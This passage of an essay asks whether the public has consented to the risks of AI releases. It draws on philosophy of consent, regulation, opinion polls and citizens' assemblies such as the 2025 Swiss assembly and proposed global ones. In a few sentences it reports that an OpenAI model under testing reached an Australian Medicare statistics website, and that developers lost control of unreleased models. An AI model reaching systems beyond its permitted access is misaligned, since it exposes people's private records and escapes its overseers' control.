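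Wong adds several objections. Comparing technologies requires an objective measure of their risks, which is questionable even for familiar technologies and unavailable when nobody knows the probabilities. The method also assumes that people's values stay the same over time and are the same in a market as elsewhere. And it lets experts who can calculate what people have implicitly accepted make decisions for them without talking to them. For AI, those experts would probably be the developers, who have the best data on their own models and a great deal of money at stake.

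### Locke's traveller and Hume's ship

The most famous argument for implied consent is John Locke's. In his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), he held that anyone who owns or uses any part of a government's territory tacitly consents to obey its laws while doing so, whether by owning land, lodging for a week, or merely travelling on the highway. A person who has consented only in this way may give up his property and leave.

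David Hume replied in *Of the Original Contract* (1748) that a poor peasant has no real choice about leaving his country if he speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on his wages. He compared this to saying that a man consents to a ship captain's authority by staying on board, when others carried him aboard asleep and he would drown if he jumped off.

Hume's objection to implied consent is even stronger when applied to AI. His peasant could have escaped his king by crossing the border if he had found the money, but nobody can escape AI by moving. For example, an American company's model reached an Australian government website without leaving its developer's computers. The Medicare patients had also never heard of the model, whereas Locke's traveller knew he was on the king's highway.

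Silence can be a way of consenting. If a choir leader asks whether anyone minds starting half an hour earlier next week and nobody speaks, the singers have agreed. They knew she was asking, they could easily have said no, and she would have listened. These conditions don't hold for a member of the public who doesn't protest against an AI release. She may not have heard of it, and if she wrote to the company, her letter would probably change nothing.

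Treating silence as consent would also still let one person veto a release, which is the problem it was supposed to solve. A company that counts silence as agreement must, in fairness, count a protest as refusal, and every large AI developer has received more than one letter of protest.

Using AI is better evidence of consent than silence is, because a user has at least done something. Ana, who asks ChatGPT about recipes and her lease, accepts the risk that its answers are wrong. If she cancelled her subscription, only that risk would go away. She would be just as exposed to what OpenAI's unreleased models do in testing and to what other people do with their agents. Since she can't avoid those risks by cancelling, keeping her subscription is no evidence that she accepts them, even though it helps pay for the industry. Similarly, many people who drive in polluted cities would vote for cleaner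 air.

It may be unfair of Ana to enjoy the benefits of AI and complain about its risks, as a defender could argue, but that would not show that she consented to the risks. The fairness argument would apply even if she had explicitly refused them. It also has little force against people who use no AI, or who use it only because their employer or city council insists.

Implied consent can work on a small scale. Suppose a museum puts a robot guide in one gallery, posts a clear notice at the entrance, and keeps the other galleries free of robots. A visitor who reads the notice and walks in has accepted the small chance that the robot will bump into her, because she knew about it and could easily have gone elsewhere. OpenAI could not have put up a notice for Medicare patients, because it did not know that its model would reach them.

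## Consent by elections, laws and representatives

Medicare patients did not agree to OpenAI's tests, but elected governments agree to many things on their citizens' behalf. A parliament can approve a dam or a nuclear waste store without asking each citizen, and most people accept this even when they dislike the result. If elected representatives approved an AI release in the same way, their approval might substitute for the consent of bystanders.

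### Can a group consent?

Suppose ten friends own a boat together and a neighbour asks to borrow it. If all ten agree, none of them has grounds to complain, because each has waived her claim. Unanimous consent is just individual consent from every member, and it fails in large groups because someone almost always refuses.

Some groups can also decide as a body. After the dispute over their blood samples, the Havasupai banished Arizona State University's researchers from tribal land, which no single member could have done. The United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (2007) calls on states to seek Indigenous peoples' free, prior and informed consent through their own representative institutions. Researchers often need a tribal government's approval before they may approach the tribe's members, but they still need each volunteer's consent. A tribal council can refuse a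 study of the tribe's origins, since that history belongs to all its members, but it cannot consent to a blood draw on a member's behalf.

An abstract from *The 13th biennal collective intentionality conference* (2021) distinguishes "distributed consent", which builds on the linked choices of individuals, from "group consent", which requires a group unified and robust enough to have the power to consent. A tribe with a council can be such a group, but the people exposed to an AI model can't, since they have no council, list of members or way of making a decision. Australia is a better candidate. Its government could have let OpenAI's model into the Medicare statistics site, because the government owns the site. Whether it could waive a patient's claim to the privacy of her own records is much less clear.

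Now suppose six of the friends want to lend the boat and four refuse. If all ten agreed when they bought it to settle such questions by majority vote, the four have no grounds to complain about the loan. If they never agreed to that, the six would be lending a boat that isn't theirs alone.

Simmons (1979), in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, finds the same problem in the classic theories of government by consent. These theories held that a government binds only people who personally consent to it, and that it is legitimate only if it binds all its citizens. One citizen could therefore make a government illegitimate by refusing to consent. Hobbes, Locke and Rousseau avoided this by letting the majority bind the rest, which contradicts the requirement of personal consent. Simmons suggests a more charitable reading, in which the founders of a state first agree unanimously to accept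 whatever government most of them choose. The majority's choice then binds only those founders, and later generations must consent for themselves.

He also mentions an obvious solution that, as far as he knows, none of these writers tried. A government could be legitimate only for the citizens who had consented to it. This might work for a club, but not for AI, because a developer cannot limit the risk of a pandemic to the people who voted yes.

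There are good arguments for majority rule, but they aren't about consent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a central defence of democracy rests on Condorcet's jury theorem. If 1,001 people vote independently on a question with a right answer, and each has a 55% chance of getting it right, the majority will be right about 99.9% of the time. This is a reason to trust a large vote on whether a dam will hold, but it doesn't show that the people living below have agreed to the dam. Similarly, a patient may refuse an operation even if every doctor in the hospital rightly recommends it.

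Majority approval is better called "collective authorisation" than consent, because consent binds only the people who give it, while a majority decision also binds those who voted against it. It therefore needs its own justification, such as a fair procedure in which the losers had an equal say and might win next time.

### Consent by a representative group

Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger tried to extend the idea of consent to groups. Their textbook *Ethics in Engineering*, first published in 1983, treats engineering as an experiment on society and proposes informed consent as the test of whether such experiments are acceptable. For cases where engineers cannot readily identify the individuals at risk, the textbook sets two conditions, quoted in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (van de Poel, 2015). First, someone must have spread the information a rational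 person would need, in a form people can understand. Second, a group representing many people of "like interests, concerns, and exposure to risk" must have consented on their behalf.

A committee of residents could plausibly speak for the people who live within a mile of a chemical plant, because they all breathe the same air and would lose their homes in the same explosion.

Requiring the committee to be unanimous would give each member a veto, which van de Poel thinks is too strict for the reasons Sven Ove Hansson gave. If a majority is enough, he doubts that the result is still informed consent, though he allows that it may be another good way of respecting people's autonomy. He also objects to the condition about information, because the information a rational person would need sometimes doesn't exist when people have little experience of using a technology.

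His objection about unanimity is correct, but it mostly concerns what to call the committee's decision. A bigger problem for AI is that the people exposed to a model do not share the same interests. A translator losing commissions, a man waiting for a new drug and a volunteer like Scott Shambaugh may want quite different things from the developer of the same model. Each could have a separate committee, but then someone would have to decide what to do when the committees disagreed.

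The philosopher Jukka Varelius defends collective informed consent against the complaint that consent always means a veto. He thinks some collective decisions should include vetoes, and in the others each person's power should depend on how much she has at stake. In his view, owning something does not by itself entitle a person to a veto. If a piece of land means nothing to its owner and other people can survive only by using it, he thinks it would be odd to let her forbid it. He also thinks people who lose out in a collective decision should get compensation.

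Suppose a dam would flood 100 homes and slightly reduce the electricity bills of 10,000 other households. If every household has one vote, the 100 lose by 10,000 to 100. If each household facing a flood has 200 votes, they win by 20,000 to 10,000. That seems fairer, and it is easy to arrange because a surveyor can identify the homes that would flood.

For a general-purpose model, nobody can say in advance how much each person has at stake, and so how many votes each should get. Translators might reasonably get extra votes because the threat to their work is obvious, but no one would have thought of giving any to a volunteer who works on a plotting library. For the worst risks, weighting votes makes no difference. If a model might kill everyone, all people have their lives at stake, so each gets the same number of votes and an ordinary majority decides. The outvoted minority has had a fair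 share of the power but has not consented.

### Who should have a say?

Any vote also requires a decision about who can vote. According to the all-affected principle, everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, traces the principle's appeal to a basic intuition about the purpose of democracy, that people should want a say in decisions that significantly affect their lives.

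By this standard, national elections are a poor way to authorise AI. American voters choose the government that regulates OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but an OpenAI model got into a website in Australia, and most Australians can't vote in American elections. Most governments have little influence either. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) counts seven major international initiatives on governing AI. Of the 193 UN member states, seven took part in all of them and 118, mostly in the Global South, took part in none.

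The all-affected principle holds that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it, which makes it hard to limit who votes on what. The political theorist Robert Goodin reads it as giving almost everyone in the world a vote on almost everything, because almost any decision might affect anyone. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* argues that this is the only coherent reading, and that it makes the principle useless for its original purpose of drawing boundaries between groups of voters. The paper adds that if people's right to take part rests on their interests, it is not obvious that they should have equal votes.

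In *Who Should Decide?*, Valentini (2024) doubts that being affected by a decision entitles anyone to a vote on it. In an example she borrows from Robert Nozick, a woman's choice of whom to marry deeply affects the suitors she rejects, but they should have no part in making it. Similarly, the candidates for a university post should not help to choose who gets it. Valentini thinks the effects on other people matter more to how a decision should be made than to who should make it. The woman should be considerate of her suitors' feelings, even though the choice is hers.

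A rival view, the all-subjected principle, gives a say only to those whom a decision coerces or commands. An AI release doesn't order anyone to do anything, so a Medicare patient would apparently get no say in it. Valentini rejects this principle too. She thinks no general rule can settle who should decide, because the answer depends on the values at stake and what is feasible.

Being affected by a decision is not enough to give someone a right to vote on it. A rejected suitor is affected, but he loses something he never had a claim to. A Medicare patient stands to lose control of her own medical records, so she has a much stronger complaint if a company in another country decides alone. Her complaint still does not prove that she should have a vote, since an international regulator that took her interests seriously might also address it.

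A vote also cannot determine who should be allowed to vote. Frederick Whelan, quoted in *Future People, the All Affected Principle*, argues that democracy is a method by which groups make decisions, so a group must exist before anyone can use it. Arrhenius, in *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered*, adds that a democratic method does not make a decision democratic if the wrong group uses it. Even a fair American referendum on releasing a model would be open to this objection, because it would leave out about 95% of the people exposed.

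Some proposals would give more people a say. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, calls for a global citizens' assembly. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that advanced AI may change society enough to require democratic consent, and that a project run by several democratic governments would be more legitimate than one run by a company. It probably would be more legitimate, at least for the citizens of those countries.

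### Who decides on releases now

At present the developer usually decides. The largest companies publish frameworks that list the dangerous abilities they test for and the safeguards they will add if a model has those abilities. But the company that wants to sell the model also writes the framework, interprets the test results and can change the rules.

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, complain that AI companies now choose their own risk limits, and contrast this with the early days of nuclear power. Chauncey Starr, who compared the risks people choose with the ones others impose on them, thought that in a democracy the expert's job ended with measuring the risk. He suggested that nuclear power should cause at most about one death a year for every 10,000 people, and aimed for far fewer. In the United States, elected representatives and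 regulators then took part in deciding how much risk was acceptable. Khlaaf and Myers West write mainly about military AI, but their complaint applies to public releases too. Kornbluh (2026), in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, reports that before selling shares to the public, Anthropic warned investors that it "may deploy models whose behavior we cannot adequately verify". Investors who disliked that risk could choose not to buy the shares, but bystanders had no similar choice.

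The US government has more power over model releases than its official policy suggests. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order says it does not require a licence. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict what companies may supply to foreigners, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. OpenAI limited its first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A Lawfare analysis published in October called this a licensing system in practice.

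Kornbluh describes the administration as reluctant to regulate, noting that President Trump said in China that the United States opposes "anything to control" the technology. Both accounts can be true, since a government may dislike general rules and still want to stop particular models. But people outside the government cannot predict what it will do, or easily tell why it allowed a particular model.

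The European Parliament passed the EU's AI Act in 2024 by 523 votes to 46. It requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, reduce the most serious risks and report serious incidents. Developers do not need approval before releasing a model, but the European Commission can order them to restrict or withdraw it afterwards. The American states of California, New York and Illinois have also passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

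Congress has three serious bills before it but has passed none of them. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, explain that each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in how much they would require:

- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model.
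- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft from three members of the House, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for harm that their models unintentionally do to third parties. Most of it would take 18 months to come into force.
- **The FRONTIER Act**, as Representative Lori Trahan has revised it, is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards.

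None of the three would override stronger state laws. The original FRONTIER Act was meant to replace the states' differing rules with uniform national ones, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Trahan was one of its first cosponsors in July.

Only the MONITOR Act would require a public body to approve each release in advance. Under the other two, a model could go on sale without approval as long as no official had blocked it.

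### Opinion polls and public buy-in

Americans have told pollsters fairly clearly that they are worried about AI. In an AP-NORC poll published on 8 October 2026, 64% of US adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, while 8% said too slowly. In a September Quinnipiac poll cited by Our World in Data, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) cites Quinnipiac findings that 91% of Americans want the country to establish safety guardrails for AI and 74% do not trust the leaders of AI companies.

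These numbers count against the claim that the public has accepted the risks, but they don't amount to a refusal either, because an attitude is different from an authorisation. Simmons defines consent as giving another person a special right to act by deliberately expressing the intention to do so. Someone who tells a pollster that AI is moving too fast is describing her opinion and doesn't intend to exercise a power over OpenAI. If she had said "about right", she wouldn't have intended to give OpenAI permission to release its next model either.

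The answers are also too vague to act on. One of the 64% may want to ban advanced AI, while another may want companies to spend an extra month on testing. People's answers depend on the options the pollster offers, as surveys of possible biobank donors found. Even a poll with a precise question and a perfect sample would differ from a vote, because voters know their answers will count and can argue about the question beforehand.

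Polls are better evidence of whether the people with authority are doing what the public wants. If 91% of Americans want guardrails and Congress passes none, its members should explain why.

In late 2025, tens of thousands of people, including researchers and public figures, signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. The ban would last until scientists broadly agree that developers will build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until there is "strong public buy-in". *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes the statement and proposes a treaty to put such a ban into effect, possibly for decades.

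The statement asks for public buy-in as well as safety. That seems right, because even if every scientist agreed that a superintelligence would be harmless, people might still not want to live in a world it had transformed. A purely technical safety test would miss that objection. But "strong public buy-in" could mean support from 60% of Americans in a poll, a referendum in every country, or a treaty that most parliaments have ratified. Some people would still refuse under any of these. The statement is best read as asking for collective authorisation by a large margin, and someone would have to decide whose votes counted and how large the margin must be.

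### "No one voted for this"

Torres (2026), in *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, accuses AI companies of deploying extremely dangerous technologies "without the consent of the people". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, concedes part of the charge. When a television interviewer asked who had elected him and Sam Altman, he replied, "No one. Honestly, no one" (Fortune, 2025). He added that he was deeply uncomfortable with a few companies making decisions about AI, and that this was one reason he favoured regulation.

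Lovely (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* that "no one voted for" the race to build machines that can replace human workers, "nor would they if given the chance". He argues that a legitimate democratic process would start by asking whether to build the technology at all, but that companies ask the public only how it would adjust the technology. Amodei has said that some kind of joint oversight by democratically elected governments may be the right direction, and that it would be "the work of years". Lovely points out that Amodei also thinks extremely powerful AI could arrive as soon as next year.

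People in a free society don't normally need an election before they invent something, even though many inventions have put other people out of work. Lovely's charge would be too broad if it applied to all inventions, since nobody voted for smartphones or container ships either. It is much stronger against someone who says, as Amodei has, that his own product could endanger humanity, because inventors have no general freedom to risk everyone's lives.

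Lovely's prediction that no public would vote for this is less well supported. Polls make it plausible for the United States, but voters might vote differently if the ballot also mentioned new medicines, or if they believed another country would build the technology anyway.

Defenders of the companies can reply that people have voted on AI indirectly. Elected governments are free to regulate it and have chosen how far to go. The European Parliament approved the AI Act, and three American states passed their own laws. Republicans promised in their 2024 platform to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI, and Donald Trump did so after winning the election. On this view, critics like Lovely were on the losing side of a democratic decision.

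This reply is largely right for Europe. Europeans who think the AI Act is too weak still had representatives who debated it and voted on it. The case is weaker for the United States, because an election gives each person one vote to cover hundreds of policies. Someone who voted for Trump because of grocery prices was not expressing a view on whether AI should be tested before release. AI has since become more prominent as a political issue. Senator Bernie Sanders told CNN that it was a major issue all over the country in the November 2026 midterms, according to Newsweek. But the Congress chosen in those elections does not meet until January, and the present one has passed very little legislation on AI.

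### Does a legislature's silence authorise?

Like the choir leader who asks about an earlier start, a company chairman in Simmons's example moves a board meeting, asks for objections and hears none. Simmons sets five conditions for taking a person's silence as consent:

1. It is clear that the situation calls for consent, and the person knows this.
2. She has a definite and reasonable period in which to object, and knows how to do it.
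3. She knows when that period ends.
4. Objecting is reasonably easy.
5. Objecting would not have extremely bad consequences for her.

The last two rule out a chairman who asks anyone with an objection to indicate it by cutting off an arm.

Simmons wrote these conditions for individual citizens, but they are a useful test for Congress too. Its members know that companies are releasing powerful models. But no company has asked Congress for permission to release one, so its silence is not a response to a request. Members also may not know enough to object. In a September letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), and other groups complained that AI companies had not been fully transparent about incidents in which they lost control of unreleased models.

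Legislatures also have no deadline for passing a bill, so the lack of a law may only mean that one has not passed yet. The number of AI bills in Congress in 2026 fits that reading, because a legislature that is content with the status quo does not usually produce so many. Members of both chambers introduced dozens of bills to regulate AI or help the industry grow (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Eleven AI bills got through committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

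Congress fails the fourth condition most clearly. A board member can object by raising her hand, but Congress can object only by passing a law, which needs a majority in the House, usually 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, and the president's signature. If every member of the House and 59 senators wanted to license AI models, the bill could still fail, and Congress would remain officially silent despite their overwhelming objection. Only the fifth condition is fairly easy to satisfy, since a member who objects may lose a donor but faces no physical harm.

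In a free country, whatever the law does not forbid is mostly allowed, so a defender might say that AI companies do not need Congress to have consented to anything. But legal permission to do something is different from consent by the people it might harm. American companies could legally sell lead paint for use in homes until 1978, and nobody thinks that Congress had authorised them to poison children. The companies were free from punishment because no law forbade the sales, but the children still had a claim not to be harmed.

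A legislature's inaction would be stronger evidence of public consent if it had considered a specific proposal. Suppose the Senate debated the MONITOR Act for a month, heard from developers and their critics, and rejected it by 70 votes to 30. The Senate would then have made a decision, and Americans who wanted licences would have lost a fair vote. But rejecting one system of control would not amount to approving every model that a company might release in the next ten years.

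The executive branch comes closer to authorising releases by silence. When a company gives the government access to a model 30 days before release, officials know which model it is and how long they have to object, and the Anthropic episode showed that they can object effectively. If they say nothing, they have arguably allowed the release. But companies do not have to take part, and The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to disclose information about the framework. Voters cannot hold officials responsible for a decision without knowing who made it or why.

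An open decision would avoid most of these problems. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) argues that law has a special claim to legitimacy because the political community makes it. It describes a public "constitution" for an AI model, which a public body would adopt openly, publish with its reasons and amend through public procedures. Voters must also be able to change their minds. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) holds that the consent of the governed includes the power to revoke it, so people need a way to report problems collectively once a system is in use. A regulator could suspend a chatbot's licence in response to such reports, but it could not recall model weights that a developer had already published.

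If Congress gave a regulator this power and the regulator approved a model, American voters would have authorised the release about as fully as they authorise a new drug or a nuclear plant. Voters who opposed the release would not have consented to it, but they would have had a say. A Medicare patient in Victoria would have neither consented nor had a say, unless her own government took part in the decision.

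## Citizens' assemblies and other deliberative bodies

Few voters have time to study AI before an election. In a minipublic, a group of citizens chosen by lot learns about one issue, discusses it, and makes a recommendation or a decision. Very few people take part, but they spend several days on the subject. Supporters hope the members will reach the conclusion the rest of the public would have reached after the same preparation. If they do, a minipublic's approval might be the closest a whole public could come to giving informed consent.

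### How a minipublic works

Researchers held minipublics on biobanks long before anyone held one on general-purpose AI. In 2007 Michael Burgess, Kieran O'Doherty and their colleagues at the University of British Columbia brought together 25 residents of the province for two weekends. According to *Genuine participation in participant-centred research initiatives*, the organisers invited people at random, then chose from those willing to take part so that the group would reflect the region. The method suits subjects that most people know little about, so members attended an information session and received a workbook. They talked in small groups, then all together. When they couldn't agree, the organisers set out the main opinions and the reasons for the disagreement.

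Most later minipublics follow the same order. Members usually also question experts, and many groups vote on the final wording of their recommendations. The recommendations go to whoever commissioned the minipublic, who is normally free to ignore them. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, promised to pass on the proposals of a citizens' convention on climate unfiltered, then immediately rejected three in 2020.

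### What people wanted from biobanks

Most of the 25 British Columbians supported biobanks in principle and agreed that biobanks needed adequate governance, according to *Evolutionary concepts in biobanking*, an account of the province's BioLibrary, which helps researchers collect tissue samples. The discussion was open-ended, so they could have decided against having biobanks at all. A second event in 2009 asked narrower questions, such as who should ask patients for consent, how, and when. The BioLibrary reported that the events had strengthened its dealings with doctors, researchers and its ethics board, since the public's wishes were in line with its own vision. This result suited the BioLibrary, and it makes it hard to tell whether the public changed anything.

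Other organisers copied the design, sometimes with clearer effects. After a deliberation in Minnesota in 2007, the Mayo Clinic set up a community advisory board for its new biobank. Western Australia's health department held a forum in 2008 and drew on it for its 2010 biobank guidelines. In Tasmania, 25 people met over two weekends to discuss a possible state biobank. *Community Engagement for Big Epidemiology* reports that they strongly supported it and made specific proposals on consent, privacy, funding and sharing any commercial benefits. *Community recommendations on biobank governance* (Dry, Garrett and colleagues, 2017) describes a Californian version in which residents of Los Angeles and San Francisco advised the University of California.

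UK Biobank consulted the public before it began recruiting in the mid-2000s. *What can data trusts for health research learn from participatory governance* reports critics' complaints that these consultations did not open the project's core assumptions to question or let the public set the agenda. People could comment on how UK Biobank should ask for consent, which is different from being asked whether they wanted such a biobank.

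The support these groups expressed is probably genuine, since surveys of the wider public also find that most people would join a biobank. People who give up two weekends to discuss medical research may be keener on it than their neighbours, but any such difference mattered little because a British Columbian who disagreed with all 25 members could still decline to give blood. The minipublic helped to design the biobank, and each donor then decided whether to join, much as Onora O'Neill proposed when she split consent into a public stage and an individual one. Bystanders to AI have no individual stage, so their consent would depend far more on the minipublic's decision.

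### Adaptive governance

Defenders of broad consent often say that good governance makes up for telling biobank donors less about each study. In *From consent to institutions* (2011), O'Doherty, Burgess and their co-authors complained that little work had gone into what this governance should look like. They proposed four principles and applied them to the BC Generations Project, a long-term study of health in British Columbia. The principles included that a biobank should treat its donors and the public as a collective body, not just as individuals, that it should deserve trust as well as win it, and that its governance structure should suit the particular biobank.

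The remaining principle, adaptive management, comes from the management of fisheries and forests. Nobody knows exactly how many fish can safely be taken from a lake, so managers set a limit, count the fish, and change the limit if the count isn't what they expected. A biobank following this principle would treat its rules as provisional. UK Biobank learned that Heliospect had used its data to develop embryo selection. An adaptive biobank could then have consulted a panel of donors and rewritten its rules before the next application.

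Letting a panel change a biobank's rules over time would solve the main problem with a consent form, which is that whoever writes it has to think of everything in advance. But a donor who agrees to adaptive rules does not know what the rules will be. The panel might vote to allow embryo selection, for example. Her agreement is worth more if some limits are fixed and the biobank tells her about changes in time for her to leave.

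Adaptive management also works only when mistakes are small enough to learn from. If managers let people catch too many trout in a lake one summer, they can close it the next. A developer can likewise fix a chatbot that gives bad tax advice, but it cannot recall published model weights, so the public would need to have its say before publication.

### What AI companies asked the public

AI companies ran their first experiments with public input between 2022 and 2024. In June 2023 the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, worked with OpenAI to find out which risks Americans wanted AI companies to measure. It asked 1,000 people, chosen to match the census, what they wanted to ensure in "making AI safe for the public". Participants ranked statements by repeatedly choosing between two of them, and could add their own.

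The Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) reports that the organization wrote 92 of the 136 statements, but that participants wrote all of the top five. The highest-ranked statement was that people should fully understand what the models are and how they work. The least popular was that we should get rid of regulations and let the technology run wild. OpenAI had agreed to consider and respond to the findings, and it met six of the participants, but it had not agreed to follow their advice.

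The Collective Intelligence Project set the question, and participants could not choose to reject deploying AI. One participant wrote that humankind "should not be dabbling in AI AT ALL", and the organisers removed the statement because they could not act on it. Removing it made sense in a project meant to help OpenAI decide what to test. But because the organisers removed the clearest refusal, no one can cite the results as evidence that participants accepted AI.

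Other companies also asked about the rules for a product, not about whether to release it. The fullest account is Hélène Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (2026). Landemore, a political theorist at Yale who helps design citizens' assemblies, advised OpenAI on one of these projects.

- **Anthropic** and the Collective Intelligence Project collected principles for a chatbot from about 1,000 Americans in 2023. In some areas a model trained on these principles gave less biased answers than one trained on the principles Anthropic had written itself. Participants could choose the chatbot's rules, but not whether there should be a chatbot.
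- **OpenAI** chose 10 teams from nearly 1,000 applicants in 2023 and paid them to try out ways of gathering public input. The teams could frame their own questions, but OpenAI had asked for ways to decide what rules AI systems should follow, so whether to release the systems was outside the programme.
- **Meta** worked with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab in 2022 to bring together nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries in small online groups. Meta chose the subject, which was bullying in its virtual reality service. It held two smaller forums on generative AI in 2023 and 2024, on matters such as how open chatbots should be with users and how long to keep their data.

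Landemore thinks these projects proved that large-scale public input is possible, and blames the companies for not building on them. Anthropic did use an AI interviewer in 2025 to ask nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries what they hoped to use AI for. But a small internal team, with input from the model and a few outside experts, wrote the new constitution for Claude that the company published in January 2026. Interviewing more users would also still leave out people who are exposed to AI without using it.

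In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) go through the stages of developing an AI system and ask where the public could have a say. The first question is whether to build and deploy the system in a given setting at all. They add that some groups may consider any use of AI there harmful, and that the best solution to a problem may not involve technology. By this standard, the companies skipped the first question and went straight to later ones.

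Minipublics can handle questions to which the answer may be no. A French convention of 185 citizens, which Landemore discussed in an interview with Democracy Technologies, met nine times to consider whether the law should allow assisted dying, and it could have recommended keeping the ban. A similar group could consider whether companies may release agents that act on the open internet without supervision. Asking the group about "AI" as a whole would be harder, since most members would want some uses and not others.

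### The Swiss assembly of 2025

In November 2025, 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland met for four days to discuss AI. The AI Center of EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, hosted the assembly in collaboration with the University of Geneva. Demoscan, an association that specialises in such events, ran it. The members chose which issues to take up within the subject EPFL had set.

Selection began with 7,000 letters to random addresses, according to the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026). Of the 734 people who answered a questionnaire, 177 were willing and able to attend, or about one in forty of those invited. The volunteers were better educated than the other respondents and less likely to be on the political right. Organisers corrected for some of this with a weighted draw that gave volunteers from under-represented groups a better chance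 of selection. In the final group, 37.5% had a degree, compared with 49% of the volunteers.

On the first day the members agreed on rules for their discussions, heard an introduction to AI, and questioned two members of parliament. On the second day they heard more experts and sorted their concerns into eight clusters. They cut these to five on the third day and set objectives for each. On the last day they drafted proposals, debated and voted on them, and watched on a large screen as the organisers edited the wording. They used no AI at any stage.

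The members asked for a federal AI office, an independent body to audit AI systems, a label for work made by humans, and a tax or levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses. They also wanted everyone to be free to choose whether to use AI. They did not ask for a ban on new models, although nobody had ruled one out. This is better evidence of public acceptance than anything the companies collected.

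The assembly is still weak evidence that people accept the worst risks. In the questionnaire, 63% of respondents were very or extremely worried that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable. The members wanted to limit how far AI systems can make decisions on their own, but none of their final proposals deals directly with losing control of them. A contributor to *World citizen assembly about AI announcement*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, had predicted that AI safety would not come up in most assemblies outside a few countries. The contributor compares this to holding a climate assembly in the early 1970s, which might have decided that air pollution mattered more, and people could have cited that conclusion for years afterwards as a reason not to act.

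The host may also have influenced the result. A professor from the EPFL AI Center gave the introductory talk and spoke again the next day, and by the end the members viewed AI more favourably than before. One of their proposals calls for lasting public funding for AI research, with EPFL as its first example. The members rated the EPFL team's neutrality 9.8 out of 11, and the team may have been neutral, but an organisation that studies AI is unlikely to invite many speakers who think the research should stop.

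So far the proposals are only advice. The EPFL AI Center describes them as a working basis for discussion and says it will look for ways to bring them into future debates.

### A global assembly on the pace of AI

Several campaigners want a citizens' body that could speak for people across countries, since forty Swiss residents cannot speak for a Medicare patient in Victoria. *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern the AI revolution* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023) argues for using citizens chosen by lot. A permanent Global Citizens' Assembly now exists, although *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* (Patel and Wilson, 2025) notes that it would deal with climate first. The campaign Citizens' Track on AI wants citizens' deliberation to become part of international AI governance, and in July 2026 it sent the United Nations recommendations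 for the next UN global dialogue on AI governance.

The most ambitious proposal came in September 2026 from Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador. They published it shortly after Dario Amodei called for slower AI progress and Sam Altman agreed. Landemore and Tang think the companies cannot slow down just by agreeing to, because American companies are racing one another and the United States is racing China. Each government fears that the other would benefit from its restraint, and American companies use the same fear to argue against regulation.

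Landemore and Tang compare both races to a stag hunt, a game theory problem that comes from Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can leave and catch a hare alone. Everyone prefers a share of the stag, so a hunter goes after a hare only if he doubts that the others will stay. The stag stands for progress slow enough to be safe, and the hare for the temporary lead that one company or country can gain by racing.

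A hypothetical example shows why trust matters. Suppose a shared slowdown is worth 10 to each company, racing is worth 4, and slowing down while someone else races is worth nothing. With one rival, a company should slow down if it is more than 40% sure that the rival will too. With five rivals, each 80% likely to slow down regardless of the others, the chance that all five do is only 33%, so the company should race even though it would prefer that they all slow down.

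Landemore and Tang argue that the companies therefore need a way to check on one another and a witness they all believe. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees, which would help the companies check on one another. But a rival has little reason to trust evaluators whom a company brought in itself and who apply limits the company wrote. Landemore and Tang want the witness to be a citizens' assembly that represents the diversity of humanity and is independent of the companies and national governments.

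Of all these proposals, this one comes closest to asking the public whether it accepts the risk, because the assembly could set a very slow pace. Its success would depend partly on whether AI really is a stag hunt. A government that expects a lead in AI to give it lasting dominance may value racing at more than 10. It would then race even if it were certain that everyone else would slow down, and its rivals would be right not to trust it. The assembly would also have to rely on the evaluators, because 100 randomly chosen people cannot inspect a data centre. It could add an impartial judgement about what the limits should be if its members were safe from pressure at home. A member from China or the United States might not feel free to vote for a limit that her government opposed.

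Landemore had set out a broader plan in August, to ask people everywhere what they want AI to do for them, "if anything", and what nobody should ever allow it to do. It has three stages, so that there is something to show if time runs out:

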